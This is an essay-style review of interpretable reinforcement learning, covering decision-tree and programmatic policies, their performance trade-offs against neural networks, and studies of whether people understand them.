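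A surrogate with very high fidelity can still miss a fault in the network. If the highway network meets 10,000 states and acts dangerously in 50, a surrogate that is wrong only in those 50 has a fidelity of 99.5%. A surrogate can also have a fault that the network lacks. Bastani and colleagues' tree for toy Pong lost from a starting position that its teacher handled correctly, so a designer who used the tree as an explanation would have looked for the fault in the network.

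Weighting can help. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) fits a simple regression to a network's behaviour, giving more weight to actions the network estimates to be much better or worse than average. This resembles VIPER's weighting and has the same limit. A network that acts dangerously may well estimate that the dangerous action is good, which makes the weights wrong in exactly the states the designer cares about.

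### What the two studies asked people to do

Each method came with a study of people reading the Ms. Pac-Man tree. Qian and Zhao recruited 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, and the ReShap study had 50 participants. In both studies, people received four game states as lists of numbers, worked out which action the tree would choose, and rated how much they trusted it. Qian and Zhao say their approach substantially improves people's understanding of the agent. The ReShap paper charts participants' answers, times and ratings but gives no averages in the text.

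One question in the ReShap study gives feature 2 as 6,187.5, feature 4 as 765.0 and feature 12 as 6,892.5. The tree in Qian and Zhao first checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.3, then whether feature 4 is at most 2,304.7, then whether feature 2 is at most 6,694.6. All three answers are yes, so the agent takes action 7. Anyone who can compare two numbers can answer correctly without knowing what the features measure or that the game has ghosts.

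So the questions test whether people can follow the tree. Neither design has a group that tries to predict the network without a tree, so neither can show that the tree helps people understand the network. Participants in the ReShap study also appear to have read a tree from the earlier method instead of one from ReShap, because the tree in the ReShap paper begins by testing feature 13, which the four questions don't include.

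High trust ratings wouldn't settle the matter either, because a plausible explanation can still mislead. Lipton gave the example of college admissions, where crediting decisions to "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

### Where the features come from

Sceptics can also use the Ms. Pac-Man tree as an argument against readable policies in general. Its tests are explicit, but they rely on inputs such as "feature 12", which is the output of a network that nobody can read. The tree replaces only the last part of the policy, and the hard part, turning images into useful features, is still left to the network. *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (2020) makes a similar point about linear policies over engineered features.

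Giving a decision tree the raw inputs instead doesn't work well. Poesia and Sampaio (2025), in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, use chess to explain why. If a tree tests one square at a time, each test gives almost no information, and a tree that stops before checking all 64 squares may miss a queen. A single good feature, such as the difference in the total value of each side's pieces, makes even a very shallow tree useful.

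Some tasks come with good features. LunarLander describes the spacecraft by its position, speed and angle, and the first split in one of the ReShap trees depends on whether the spacecraft is falling faster than 0.05. Even for LunarLander, the printed trees show only three levels, while the reported scores are for the full trees.

iTRACE, the method in *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025), tries to get named features from images automatically:

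1. GPT-4o looks at example images and lists the features that matter for the agent's next action.
2. An image program outlines the objects, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes code that calculates the features from the outlines.
3. The code is too slow for training, so a small network learns to produce the same values directly from the images.
4. Reinforcement learning trains a tree on these values. Its leaves contain short linear formulas, as in Paleja and colleagues' trees.

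For a skiing game, the features include the positions of the next gate and the nearest tree. For a highway simulator, they include the positions of the car and the nearest vehicle in each lane, much like the features a person might choose. In all three test environments, the tree did better than a network given the same features and nearly as well as a network trained on the images. The researchers didn't test whether people understood the result.

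A variable with a good name can still have a bad value. The researchers had Claude write 50 versions of the code for each environment and chose the largest group of versions with identical outputs. That group contained 72% of the versions in skiing but only 4%, or two versions, in the highway simulator, where 90% of the versions gave an output that never changed from image to image. The researchers attributed most of the disagreement to different ways of scaling distances.

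The small network in step 3 adds its own errors. On the highway, its mean squared error was about 0.02 or 0.03 for vehicles in the neighbouring lanes but 1.15 for another feature. Judging by the order in which the paper lists the features, that one is the position of the vehicle directly ahead. Even if the tree has a sensible rule about that vehicle, the agent could still hit it because the network estimated its position wrongly.

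So automatically naming the features answers part of the objection. A designer knows what each test is supposed to measure and can check it against the images, which isn't possible with a label like "feature 12". But the tree still depends on a network, and someone has to check the tests.

### Fifty thousand lines of features

LeaPR, the method in Poesia and Sampaio's paper, removes the network from the finished model. A language model writes each feature as a short Python function with a one-sentence description. In the better of two versions, the program grows a decision tree by repeatedly picking the leaf with the most errors. It gives the language model the tests that lead to that leaf and some examples from it, and the language model proposes new features that might separate those examples. Early features for chess are as simple as the total value of the pieces. Later ones are more specific,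 such as a 51-line function that measures how close each side's advanced pawns are to promotion.

LeaPR learns to predict outcomes and doesn't use reinforcement learning. In chess, it learned to estimate White's chance of winning from 200,000 positions rated by Stockfish, a leading chess program. To turn this into a policy, Poesia and Sampaio picked the move that led to the best estimate, then counted how often it matched Stockfish's choice:

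| Model | Training positions | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0 | 11.4% |
| Trees on the raw board | 200,000 | 14.5% |
| LeaPR | 200,000 | 33.5% |
| Transformer network | 50 million | 30.3% |
| Transformer network | 500 million | 58.5% |

LeaPR did slightly better than a network trained on 250 times as many positions. But the network kept improving with more data, while Poesia and Sampaio saw negligible benefit from training their trees on more than 200,000 positions.

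The features can run to 50,000 lines of code, so this model is no longer readable as a whole. There can be up to 1,000 functions, and reading that many at five minutes each would take two working weeks. The final predictor is a forest of 500 trees, each up to 50 levels deep, so one estimate can take 25,000 tests, and the policy needs an estimate for every legal move. By Lipton's standard, a person can't simulate even a single decision. People can still read the individual functions, which are ordinary code, and test each one on a few positions.

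To find out which parts matter, Poesia and Sampaio used SHAP values, the same kind of post hoc explanation that sceptics recommend for networks. They trained another LeaPR model to tell land birds from water birds in photographs. It correctly classified every land bird shown on land but only 84% of those shown over water. For one of the mistakes, two of the three most influential features were measurements of vegetation, so the model was relying on the background instead of the bird. The explanation was understandable because the features had names. The same calculation on the Ms. Pac-Man network would have identified only a numbered feature, such as feature 12. Named features therefore help people who want to explain a complicated model at least as much as people who want to replace it.

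### Agents built on language models

The sceptics' best argument is that an agent built on a large language model would be hard to replace with a decision tree. Such an agent may take in emails, web pages and screenshots, and it writes its actions as text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a tree that could produce all of them would need at least 100,000 leaves. It would also be hard to find useful tests for the tree's branches. For example, knowing whether an email contains the word "delete" is, on its own, little help in choosing an action.

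This argument also counts against simple surrogates. SILVER uses a boundary state for each pair of actions, so it needed 153 for the 18 actions in Road Runner and would need about 5 billion for a language model with 100,000 tokens. ReShap doesn't compare pairs of actions, but its tree would still need at least one leaf per token. Both papers leave language models to future work and suggest treating the prompt as the observation and each output token as an action. That unit seems too small, because a person supervising the agent has no use for explanations of individual tokens, such as commas.

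A tree of the next few steps looks more promising. A designer could group the agent's text into actions such as "read a file", "run a program" and "send a message", and an analyst could see which was likely to come next. The simulator would be the difficult part, because it would have to predict how websites, programs and people respond. If its predictions were poor, the tree would give the analyst false reassurance.

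For a narrower job, the designer can have a language model write a program that controls the agent, as Bosio and colleagues did for simulated robots. People can then read the policy, but the agent can no longer respond to anything the program's inputs leave out.

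## How much performance a readable policy loses

Researchers disagree about how much performance a readable policy has to lose. In their work on factory scheduling, Hu and colleagues say that deeper programs perform better but are harder to understand. Xiong and colleagues say that their small trees stay transparent "without compromising performance". In their 2025 evaluation, Kohler and colleagues conclude that making a policy more interpretable doesn't necessarily lower its return and sometimes raises it.

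Claims about how much performance a readable policy loses partly concern different measures. Agreement is the share of states in which the policy takes the same action as its teacher, while return is the total reward it collects. Return can also differ between the training task and a changed task, such as one with a new road. A policy can score well on one of these measures and badly on another.

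### Agreement and return

Trees that agree with the teacher equally often can crash at very different rates. Suppose the highway car's teacher makes 500 decisions on a drive, and in five of them any action except braking causes a crash. A tree that gets only those five wrong agrees with the teacher 99% of the time but crashes on every drive. A tree that gets a random 1% of decisions wrong makes all five critical decisions correctly on $0.99^5$, or about 95%, of its drives. A tree that is also wrong 1% of the time, but only on an empty road, never crashes.

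A simplified policy can also earn a high return when it often disagrees with the original. In *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020), Pouget, Chockler and colleagues tested how many of a trained policy's decisions matter. They ran the policy many times and, in randomly chosen states, made it repeat its previous action instead of choosing a new one. They then compared successful and failed runs to score how important the policy's own choice was in each state, using formulas designed to locate bugs in programs. Finally, they kept the policy's choices only in the highest-scoring states.

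On CartPole, the simplified policy kept 90% of the original return while using the original policy on 22% of steps. On Pong, it needed the original policy on 42% of steps. On the remaining steps it repeated the previous action, which was sometimes what the original policy would have chosen, so the two policies agreed more often than these figures suggest. Atlantis and StarGunner needed the original policy on 99% of steps, and in six of the 23 Atari games the simplified policy never reached 90% of the original return. Pouget and colleagues attribute some of these failures to test runs that covered too few of the game's states.

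In the same study, a good CartPole policy and a poor one agreed on 80% of actions in the most important tenth of states. They differed mostly in less important states, perhaps because policies learn the critical decisions first. A low return therefore doesn't always come from a few disastrous mistakes, and a designer should also look for many small ones.

### Limits on size

To measure what a size limit costs, a designer needs the best tree of that size, since a worse tree may just reflect a poor search. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, used their solver OMDT to look for the best tree with at most eight leaves on 13 small problems. In the table below, 0 is the return of a random policy and 1 is that of the best policy of any size. The solver had two hours for each problem, and VIPER copied a teacher that was already optimal:

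| Problem | VIPER | OMDT | Did OMDT prove its tree the best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D navigation | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Inventory management | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Frozen lake, 4×4 | 0.67 | 0.96 | Yes |
| Frozen lake, 8×8 | 0.83 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Frozen lake, 12×12 | 0.19 | 0.68 | No |
| Tiger and antelope | −0.10 | 0.52 | No |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.80 | 0.43 | No |

OMDT's trees came close to the best possible return on eight of the 13 problems. On the two smaller frozen lakes, the limit of eight leaves reduced the return by 4 or 5%, and no tree of that size can do better. On 3D navigation, OMDT's tree earned the optimal return with seven tests, while a tree that exactly reproduced the optimal policy needed 68.

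The low scores are harder to interpret because the solver ran out of time. VIPER's tic-tac-toe tree reached 0.80 with eight leaves, so most of OMDT's shortfall there came from an unfinished search. An eight-leaf tree also can't use more than eight different actions, so in tic-tac-toe it can never play at least one of the nine squares. But an eight-leaf tree still earned the maximum in the inventory problem, which has 100 possible actions.

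Vos and Verwer conclude that there is no trade-off between readability and performance in small environments. Their results support this for eight problems, the largest with 533 states. Xiong and colleagues make a similar claim for larger problems, but their scores don't support it. Their eight-leaf trees scored 1.00 on one network protocol and 0.0001 on another. If 1 again means the best policy of any size, the second tree is practically useless.

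### Boundaries that an ordinary tree can't draw

A tree can also lose performance because its tests are the wrong kind. Suppose a state has two features, $x$ and $y$, both between 0 and 1, and the right action depends on whether $y$ is greater than $x$. The boundary between the two actions is the diagonal of a square. Axis-parallel tests can split the square only along vertical and horizontal lines, so the tree has to approximate the diagonal with steps.

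One way is to cut $x$ into $m$ equal strips and give each strip its own threshold for $y$. The best threshold is the height at which the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip. The tree is then wrong in two small triangles per strip, each with two sides of length $1/(2m)$ and therefore an area of $1/(8m^2)$. Over all the strips, the error is

$$m \times 2 \times \frac{1}{8m^2} = \frac{1}{4m}.$$

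A tree that tests one variable at a time needs 25 strips to reduce the error to 1%. Each strip needs two leaves, so the tree has 50 leaves and 49 tests. Reducing the error to 0.1% takes 500 leaves. A single oblique test of whether $y - x$ is above 0 makes no errors.

Many control problems have boundaries like this. A car on a highway closes in on the car in front when it is moving faster, and a Pong paddle should move up when the ball is above it. In an ordinary tree, a reader would have to work through dozens of thresholds to see that they all approximate one comparison. INTERPRETER's difference features supply that comparison directly, which helps explain how its small trees could match their teachers on most of the Atari games.

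How much return the tree loses depends on where the agent spends its time. All the tree's errors lie close to the diagonal, where the two actions are often worth nearly the same. Suppose the wrong action reduces the return by $|y - x|$. With only five strips, the tree is wrong in 5% of the square, but its average loss is $1/(24m^2) = 1/600$, which is 0.5% of the $1/3$ lost by a policy that is always wrong. However, this average assumes that the agent visits every part of the square equally often. A good controller tends to keep the system near the boundary, with the pole upright or the paddle level with the ball, so it may meet the errors constantly, and the small losses can add up. Bastani and colleagues had to repair their tree for toy Pong, which lost because its paddle swung back and forth and missed the ball.

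Oblique tests are harder to read when they involve many features. A test on the difference between two speeds is easy to understand, but a general oblique test in a game with 180 state variables could have 180 weights. Kohler and colleagues criticise earlier work that proved a small oblique tree can solve certain mazes perfectly, but assumed the tree was interpretable because it was a tree.

### The 2025 evaluation

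Kohler and colleagues copied trained networks from a public collection into ordinary trees, oblique trees, linear policies and small networks. They made roughly 40,000 copies, about 35,000 for eight classic control tasks, 5,000 for four simulated robots and 400 for four Atari games. The trees came in five sizes, from 4 to 128 nodes, and the small networks in four, from 2×2 to 16×16. For each task, they chose the best policy of each class and ran it for another 100 episodes, so that a lucky score in the first test wouldn't count.

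The two measures of readability were computing time per action and size in bytes, both taken after every policy had been rewritten as plain Python. Without the rewriting, measurements for policies of the same class were nearly identical, even when one policy had many times more parameters than another, because the same library code ran them all.

Policies can rank differently in readability depending on whether it is measured by computing time or by size. A network for LunarLander with two hidden layers of 16 units needs 448 multiplications for each action, while a balanced tree with 64 leaves needs only six tests. Trees were therefore more readable than networks by computing time. By size, a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters, because the branches a tree doesn't use for a given action still count towards its size. Rewriting policies before measuring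 them doesn't suit programs whose loops depend on the state, because their rewritten size would change from step to step.

No class of policy was best in every environment. Networks tended to earn the highest returns on classic control, and trees did so on the Atari games. When Kohler and colleagues weighed return against readability, a tree was the best choice for Pong and a small network for LunarLander, whichever measure of readability they used. The smallest network they tried would have only 28 weights on LunarLander, so this result somewhat supports Lipton's argument that a compact network can be more readable than a large tree.

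Averaged over all the classes and sizes, the copies closed roughly 80 to 90% of the gap between a random policy and the teacher on classic control. On the robots they closed at most about a third of the gap, and on Atari about a fifth. These averages understate what a carefully chosen policy can do, because they include very small policies that were unlikely to succeed. Some fairly readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 state variables, and HalfCheetah, which has 17.

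No policy solved Seaquest, which has 180 state variables and 18 actions. One likely reason is that a balanced tree with 64 leaves checks at most six variables before it acts, and those six may not describe the shark, submarine or missile about to hit the player. A program with a loop could check each enemy in turn, but policies in the four classes can't contain loops. The networks were also tiny, so the result doesn't show that every readable policy must fail at Seaquest.

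To find out which tasks have readable policies, Kohler and colleagues trained a model to predict a policy's computing time and size from seven properties of the task. The number of state variables was the strongest predictor of both, with 81% of the total importance for computing time and 36% for size. This is partly because a linear policy needs more multiplications when there are more state variables (8 for CartPole and 3,240 for Seaquest). The importance scores are based on only 16 tasks, and they concern how readable a policy is rather than how much return it loses.

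### Solving a task and matching the teacher

A policy can "solve" a task and still perform much worse than its teacher. Kohler and colleagues count HalfCheetah as solved at a return of 3,000. The large tree that Ringer and Tokic copied from a network easily passed that mark, but its return was 44% lower than the network's.

The score that counts as solving a task varies between papers. Ringer and Tokic count Walker2d as solved at 1,500, which their tree passed, but it would have failed the 2025 evaluation's threshold of 2,000. On Pendulum, their tree scored −207, which narrowly missed their threshold of −200 but would have passed the 2025 evaluation's threshold of −400. Some tasks have no official threshold, and both groups chose some of their own. A designer who wants to know how much performance a readable policy loses would do better to compare it with the best network available for the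 same task.

By that standard, the claim that there need be no trade-off holds on most classic control tasks, many small problems whose rules the designer knows completely, and some Atari games. On the classic control tasks, Ringer and Tokic's trees equalled their teachers on continuous MountainCar, at 94, and nearly did on Acrobot, at −86 against −84. Among the robots, their tree equalled its teacher on Swimmer, at 355. On HalfCheetah, the claim holds for INTERPRETER's trees but not for Ringer and Tokic's. It fails most clearly on robots that have to keep their balance. On Walker2d, Ringer and Tokic's tree lost 54% of the teacher's return with up to 1,024 leaves, and INTERPRETER also failed.

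### What simplicity can gain

Some simple policies get higher returns than their teachers. Researchers often attribute this to regularisation, in which limiting a model's complexity stops it from learning accidental details of its training data. A tree does this when it gives one action to many states, which removes a network's occasional mistakes. This can also remove correct exceptions, as pruning nearly uniform branches can, so the same simplification can raise or lower the return.

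For a fixed task, raising the limit on a policy's size can't reduce the best possible return, because every smaller policy is still allowed. So when a simple policy beats a complex one on the task they were both trained for, the complex one wasn't the best possible policy within its size limit. For example, the LunarLander tree outscored its teacher. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the teacher had overfitted, but it was also weak, with a return of 149, well short of the usual mark of 200. They report that pruning sometimes raised the return on Acrobot too, but they didn't test the cause in either case. On Pong, Kohler and colleagues found that only policies above a certain level of readability solved the game, but that may be because trees suit Pong better than small networks do, rather than because simplicity itself helps.

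Simplicity could help more on changed tasks, where a policy that fits its training task too closely may fail. The racing programs of Verma and colleagues, which finished on new tracks where the network crashed, seemed to show this. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly. They trained new networks with a more cautious reward,

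$$\beta V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|d|,$$

where $V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ is its angle to the track and $d$ is its distance from the centre line. The original reward had $\beta = 1$, and they reduced it to 0.5. For a car at an angle of 0.3 radians and a distance of 0.3, the original reward rises by 0.36 for each unit of speed, while the cautious one falls by 0.12. The cautious network therefore learns to slow down when it is off line. These are the lap times on the new tracks, with the share of cautious networks that finished:

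| New track | Program | Original network | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

The percentages cover only networks that learned to finish their training track, 13 of 30 on the easier track and 4 of 15 on the harder one. Training a cautious network was therefore unreliable. But the networks that did learn show that much of the program's advantage on new tracks came from careful driving, which a designer can also get by changing the reward.

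Rajabpour and colleagues found something similar with Karel, the grid agent for which LEAPS wrote programs with loops. They gave a simple network the same limited perceptions as the programs, plus its own last action. The last action matters because the squares around the agent can look the same whether it is going up the stairs or down. The network got a perfect return of 1.00 on four of five tasks, both on the small training grids and on 100-by-100 grids. LEAPS's programs kept their perfect scores on the stairs and the maze, but on the large grid their return fell from 0.81 to 0.21 for topping off markers and from 0.45 to 0 for harvesting. An agent can therefore cope with larger grids without a loop, and having one doesn't guarantee that it will. The limited inputs seem to have mattered more, because they left the network with fewer irrelevant details to learn from.

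Programs lost less performance than networks in a parking task where the agent had to get out of a tighter space than any it had practised on. The programs' average success rate fell from 26% in training to 16% in the test, while the networks' fell from 86% to 18%. Two of the 30 programs and none of the 15 networks succeeded in all 100 test cases, but neither kind of policy was reliable overall.

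Rajabpour and colleagues argue that programs are strongest on tasks that need an organised memory, such as a list of places still to explore. They built a maze with few walls to follow and had a language model write programs for it. After 21 rounds, the model produced breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores the nearest squares first. The program scored 1.00 on 20-by-20 and 100-by-100 mazes, while a network with memory scored about 0.1 on both. But the program requires the agent to jump between distant squares as it searches, so a robot that has to walk through the maze couldn't use it as written.

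## Whether people understand these policies better

One reason to accept a lower return is that people can understand the policy, but for years researchers mostly assumed that they could. In 2020, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* noted that Roth and colleagues had not tested their decision trees on people, so it was unclear how much easier the trees were to understand than a network. Topin and Veloso had shown that their policy graphs grow slowly as the number of states increases, but such a graph may still be hard to read.

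Policies written as programs were also rarely tested for interpretability. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, observed that researchers usually printed a program and claimed it was interpretable. They suspect researchers skipped proper tests because of the cost, since participants must know both the task and programming. They also point out that a neural network is itself a program in a language for stacking layers, so calling a policy a program doesn't show that anyone can understand it.

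Kohler and colleagues cite user studies in which people found decision trees easier to understand than linear formulas, oblique trees and networks. Those studies date from 2010 to 2014 and concern classifiers rather than policies.

Silva and colleagues, who trained soft trees and then hardened them, ran a user study comparing policies in the form of a decision tree, a rule list (if-then rules checked in order) and a neural network. Saulières cites it as evidence that the trees are more interpretable than the network. An advantage over a network is the easiest kind to show, because working out one action of even a small network by hand can take thousands of multiplications. Comparisons with a network don't help a designer who has already decided against one and needs to choose between readable forms.

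### Ways to measure understanding

In the most common test, participants see a state or a short clip and predict what the agent will do next. Researchers score the predictions for accuracy and often record response times, which mean little on their own because a fast answer may be a guess. They also ask participants to rate how clear, useful or trustworthy the explanation seems. Qian and colleagues collected accuracy, response times and ratings for their Ms. Pac-Man tree, but their participants only had to follow a printed tree.

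Another test is to ask people to state the agent's rule in their own words. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predicted an AI system's decisions and wrote down the rule they thought it followed. Of the 14 who stated the rule correctly, 12 predicted at least 80% of the decisions. But some people predicted accurately without being able to state the rule, and the two measures matched less well when only 85% of the explanations were correct.

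Someone who watches the highway car may learn that it brakes when the gap is short and the left lane is blocked, and so correctly predict what it does in nearly every clip. But they may never notice that it keeps going at 20 m/s or less, which is the fault the designer most needs to find. Zhang and colleagues looked for this kind of knowledge more directly by asking participants to watch a clip of a game and write down the causes and effects they saw while reasoning aloud.

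Ratings and predictions can disagree because they measure different things. Madumal and colleagues' causal explanations improved people's predictions in StarCraft II without significantly changing their trust. Conversely, a familiar sentence may seem clear even if the reader can't apply it to a new state, and most participants never find out how many predictions they got right. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) addressed this by telling participants their accuracy before they gave ratings, but someone who has just learned that they scored well may rate the explanation highly for that reason alone.

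### One driving policy in four formats

The best direct comparison of readable forms is by Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*. They took one policy for a simulated car on a three-lane highway and presented it in four ways:

- a decision tree
- a basic text, generated from the tree with a template
- a simplified text, with plainer wording and indentation
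- a program made of if-else statements

All four describe the same policy, so any difference in understanding should come from the format. The researchers recruited 231 people through Mechanical Turk and gave each person one format. Only 46 of them reported any experience of computer science. Each session went as follows:

1. Watch a one-minute video of the car, which ends either at the finish line or in a crash.
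2. Watch four eight-second clips. After each, choose the car's next sequence of actions from five options, and say how confident you are.
3. Do the prediction tasks again, now with the explanation.
4. Rate the explanation for usefulness, ease of use, trust and two similar qualities.

Besides counting correct answers, Tambwekar and Gombolay calculated a score that takes confidence into account. Each correct answer adds the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1, and each wrong answer subtracts it. The score is the total from the round with the explanation minus the total from the round without it. Someone who is wrong and very confident without the explanation (−0.8), then right and moderately confident with it (+0.6), gains 1.4 on that question. The largest possible gain over four questions is 8.

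The tree led to the best predictions. People given the tree answered about 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than people given the simplified text (p < 0.001), and about 1.1 more than people given the basic text (p < 0.01). Compared with the simplified text, confidence scores were 2.5 points higher for the tree and 1.4 points higher for the program. The tree probably helps because each answer lets the reader ignore the other branch, while a reader of the text has to work out which sentences apply.

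Participants rated the simplified text significantly more useful than either the tree or the program, although it had helped them less. They rated the program harder to use than the other three formats. Tambwekar and Gombolay say that people found language more usable than the tree, which is slightly too strong, because participants did not rate the tree significantly worse than the texts for ease of use. No format had a significant effect on trust.

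The less computing experience people had, the better they did with the simplified text relative to the tree and the program. In the ratings, the advantage of text over the program also shrank with experience. The paper reports the size of these shifts but not each group's average score, so it isn't clear whether beginners predicted better with the text than with the tree, or whether the tree's lead was just smaller for them. The result also depends on few people, since 46 participants with some experience come to only about a dozen per format.

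The participants' comments help explain the low ratings for the program. One called it "functionally useless" for the task, and another said it made them second-guess their first choice. By contrast, a participant with the tree said it had helped them focus on the other car that mattered most to the decision. Seeing the car crash in the opening video worsened people's attitude to the agent but had no significant effect on their predictions.

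This is fairly strong evidence for trees over text, because the prediction task is close to what a supervisor would have to do and the sample is large for this field. But participants spent about 20 minutes with a simulated car, and Tambwekar and Gombolay acknowledge that people might prefer a different format with practice. They also tested only one policy. The tree's advantage might grow with a larger policy, because long texts are tedious to search, or it might vanish if the tree no longer fitted on a screen.

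### Reading a policy while working with the agent

Understanding an agent doesn't necessarily help a person work with it. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested understanding and teamwork separately in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*. In their task, a person and a simulated robot work together to build a house of 89 objects in Minecraft. The robot collects materials and makes some of the parts, but only the person can build the house.

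The robot runs on two decision trees, each with two levels of tests and four leaves. It uses the first to infer what the person is doing and the second to choose its own action based on that inference. The second tree changes as construction progresses. The researchers designed both trees by hand, as stand-ins for trees that an algorithm might learn.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched three sessions of about ten minutes each. They saw no explanation in one session, a short phrase with the outputs of the trees in another, and the full trees with the active branches highlighted in the third. Every two minutes, the researchers hid the game and asked multiple-choice questions. The table shows where each explanation significantly improved the answers compared with no explanation:

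| What the questions were about | Short phrase | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening now | No | No |
| How the robot makes decisions | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| What the robot will do next | No | Yes (p < 0.05) |

Besides the robot's next action, the last row includes questions about what the robot would do if the inputs were different and which inputs would lead it to do something helpful. A designer has to answer questions like these when changing a policy, and only the trees helped people answer them.

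In the second experiment, 30 other people built the house with the robot as quickly as they could. All had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Each first built the house alone. Their times fell into two clusters, so Paleja and colleagues called the 17 faster people experts and the other 13 novices. Everyone then worked with the robot three times, once with each kind of explanation.

Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with no explanation or with the trees, which gave them no significant benefit. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without. They were also slower with both trees displayed than with only the one that determined the robot's action. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts could already anticipate a cooperative robot, so reading the explanations wasted their time.

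Even so, participants rated the robot with the trees as more intelligent than the robot with no explanation and felt closer to it. They also trusted it more when the display showed only one tree. In the driving study, people had rated the tree as less useful than the text, although the tree helped them more. Here they gave high ratings to an explanation that didn't make their team faster. Ratings can therefore make an explanation seem either less or more helpful than it is.

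The groups in the second experiment were small, and the researchers decided on them only after seeing the building times. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) gives only weak support to the result for experts. Its participants tended to do better without explanations, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.136). People who heard the explanations improved faster than those who read them, though they did no better in the end. The faster improvement would make sense if explanations hurt performance partly by taking people's eyes off the game.

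The two experiments are compatible. The trees helped people who had time to watch and answer questions, but hindered skilled people working under time pressure. Someone designing an agent before deployment usually has time to study a tree. A colleague who works with the finished agent may do better with a short phrase or no explanation.

### A language model as the reader

Since studies with people are slow and expensive, researchers have looked for substitutes. The size and computing time measured by Kohler and colleagues don't involve any reader at all. Bashir and colleagues use a large language model, GPT-4, as the reader instead. Their test works as follows:

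1. Give one copy of the model a program and a description of its programming language, and ask for an explanation that someone with no programming knowledge could follow.
2. Have another copy check the explanation for programming jargon, and ask for a new one if it finds any.
3. Give the explanation and the language description to a third copy, which tries to write the program again without having seen it.
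4. Run both programs and measure how similarly they behave.

The LINT score of a set of $n$ programs is the average similarity,

$$\text{LINT} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{\pi} B(\pi, \pi'),$$

where $\pi'$ is the reconstruction of program $\pi$ and $B$ ranges from 0 for completely different behaviour to 1 for identical behaviour. Bashir and colleagues make five reconstructions from each explanation and count the best one. The ban on jargon and line-by-line instructions is essential. Without it, the first copy could simply dictate all the weights of a neural network, and the network would get a perfect score.

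To validate the score, they first compared ten short C programs, for tasks such as sorting and finding prime numbers, with winning entries from a contest for deliberately unreadable code. The model reconstructed all the ordinary programs and none of the contest entries.

They then tested 20 policies that a search algorithm had written for MicroRTS, the simplified war game. To make these harder to read, they added 10 or 23 lines of code that had no effect on the agent's behaviour. They compared each reconstruction with the original by its actions in the same states and by its results (win, draw or loss) against ten opponents:

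| Program compared with the original | Same actions | Same results |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the original policy | 0.945 | 0.840 |
| Reconstruction after adding 10 useless lines | 0.866 | 0.705 |
| Reconstruction after adding 23 useless lines | 0.732 | 0.490 |
| A random policy from the same set | 0.733 | 0.615 |

The score fell as the researchers added more useless code. With 23 extra lines, the reconstruction was no closer to the original than a policy picked at random from the same set. Scores for ten policies written by people also fell, but by less, from 0.98 to 0.85 for matching actions.

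The model may have learned about the game in training, in which case it could write a similar policy even from a poor explanation. To check this, Bashir and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of the map, but no explanation of the original policy, and asked for a program that would play well. The best of five attempts matched the original's results against only 42% of opponents, compared with 84% for the reconstructions, so general training on the game was not enough. But a vague explanation could still have given the model a hint, with its training supplying the rest. Bashir and colleagues report no such check for the C programs, where the concern is greater because a model can write a program to "sort a list" with little further explanation.

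The model may also understand an explanation that a person would not. Bashir and colleagues concede that GPT-4 may know more about strategy games than a beginner who hopes to learn from the policy. According to the explanation in one of their examples, a unit that can't train workers remains idle and so serves as a guard. In both the original and the reconstructed program, however, the unit attacks any enemy within range. The copy that wrote the reconstruction also had a description of the programming language, whereas a person with only the explanation might well expect the unit to do nothing.

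The same example shows that a reconstructed policy can lose a detail and still behave like the original. The original policy gives worker training priority over everything else, but the reconstruction does not. The two behave alike because, at the start of a match, the player can't yet afford or carry out the competing actions. On a map where the player starts with a barracks, the reconstruction might train soldiers first.

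Bashir and colleagues say that user studies should remain the gold standard. They didn't compare their scores with how well human readers performed, so a high score is not evidence that a driver or a factory operator would understand the policy. The score still seems useful for comparing versions of a program during development, for example to spot that a search algorithm has started adding useless code. Bashir and colleagues warn against making it the goal of the search, because the explanations might then start to encode the program in a form that people can't read.

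### Size, familiar ideas and the choice of reader

None of these studies with people varied the size of a policy while keeping the task the same. Paleja and colleagues, whose trees had four leaves each, call this important future work. Their experts were slower with two trees on screen than with one, so even eight leaves can be too many for someone in a hurry. Ringer and Tokic say that the trees researchers extract from networks often remain too large for people to understand reliably. That is very plausible for trees with hundreds of leaves, but they don't test it on people, and nobody knows the limit for a patient reader.

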